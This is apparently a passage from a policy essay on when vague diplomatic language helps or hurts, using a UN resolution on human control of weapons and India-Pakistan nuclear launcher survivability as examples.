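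Diplomats also value vague language because it lets governments agree. The drafters of resolution 80/23 softened it to win votes, and Egypt's delegate, who supported it, regretted how much ambition it had lost. If the drafters had defined human control precisely, some of the 118 governments that voted for it might have abstained. A loosely worded commitment can at least put the subject on next year's agenda, as this one did.

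These arguments justify some kinds of ambiguity much better than others. India is less likely to attack if it is unsure where Pakistan's launchers are, because it cannot count on destroying them, but Pakistan is more willing to fire early if it is unsure whether India could find them. Both governments could stay silent about locations, numbers and performance, and still say clearly that an accident had happened, that a drone exercise was coming or that a new program had no connection with nuclear command.

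The objection about exclusions doesn't justify the original sentence either. "Every threat" includes the rival's nuclear missiles, so a frightened listener had already noticed the use that the minister hoped nobody would ask about. The minister might avoid the subject without excluding anything by leaving out "every threat" and talking only about radar. His speech would lose only a good line, and the narrower wording would probably be safer than a list of promises with a conspicuous omission.

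Clear language is of limited help, however, on the hardest point, which is whether India can find Pakistan's launchers. India cannot reassure Pakistan by announcing that its surveillance is too poor to find them. Admitting this, if it were true, would weaken India's position, and Pakistan would not believe it. India could do more for Pakistan's confidence by accepting, without comment, that Pakistan will build decoys and move its launchers.
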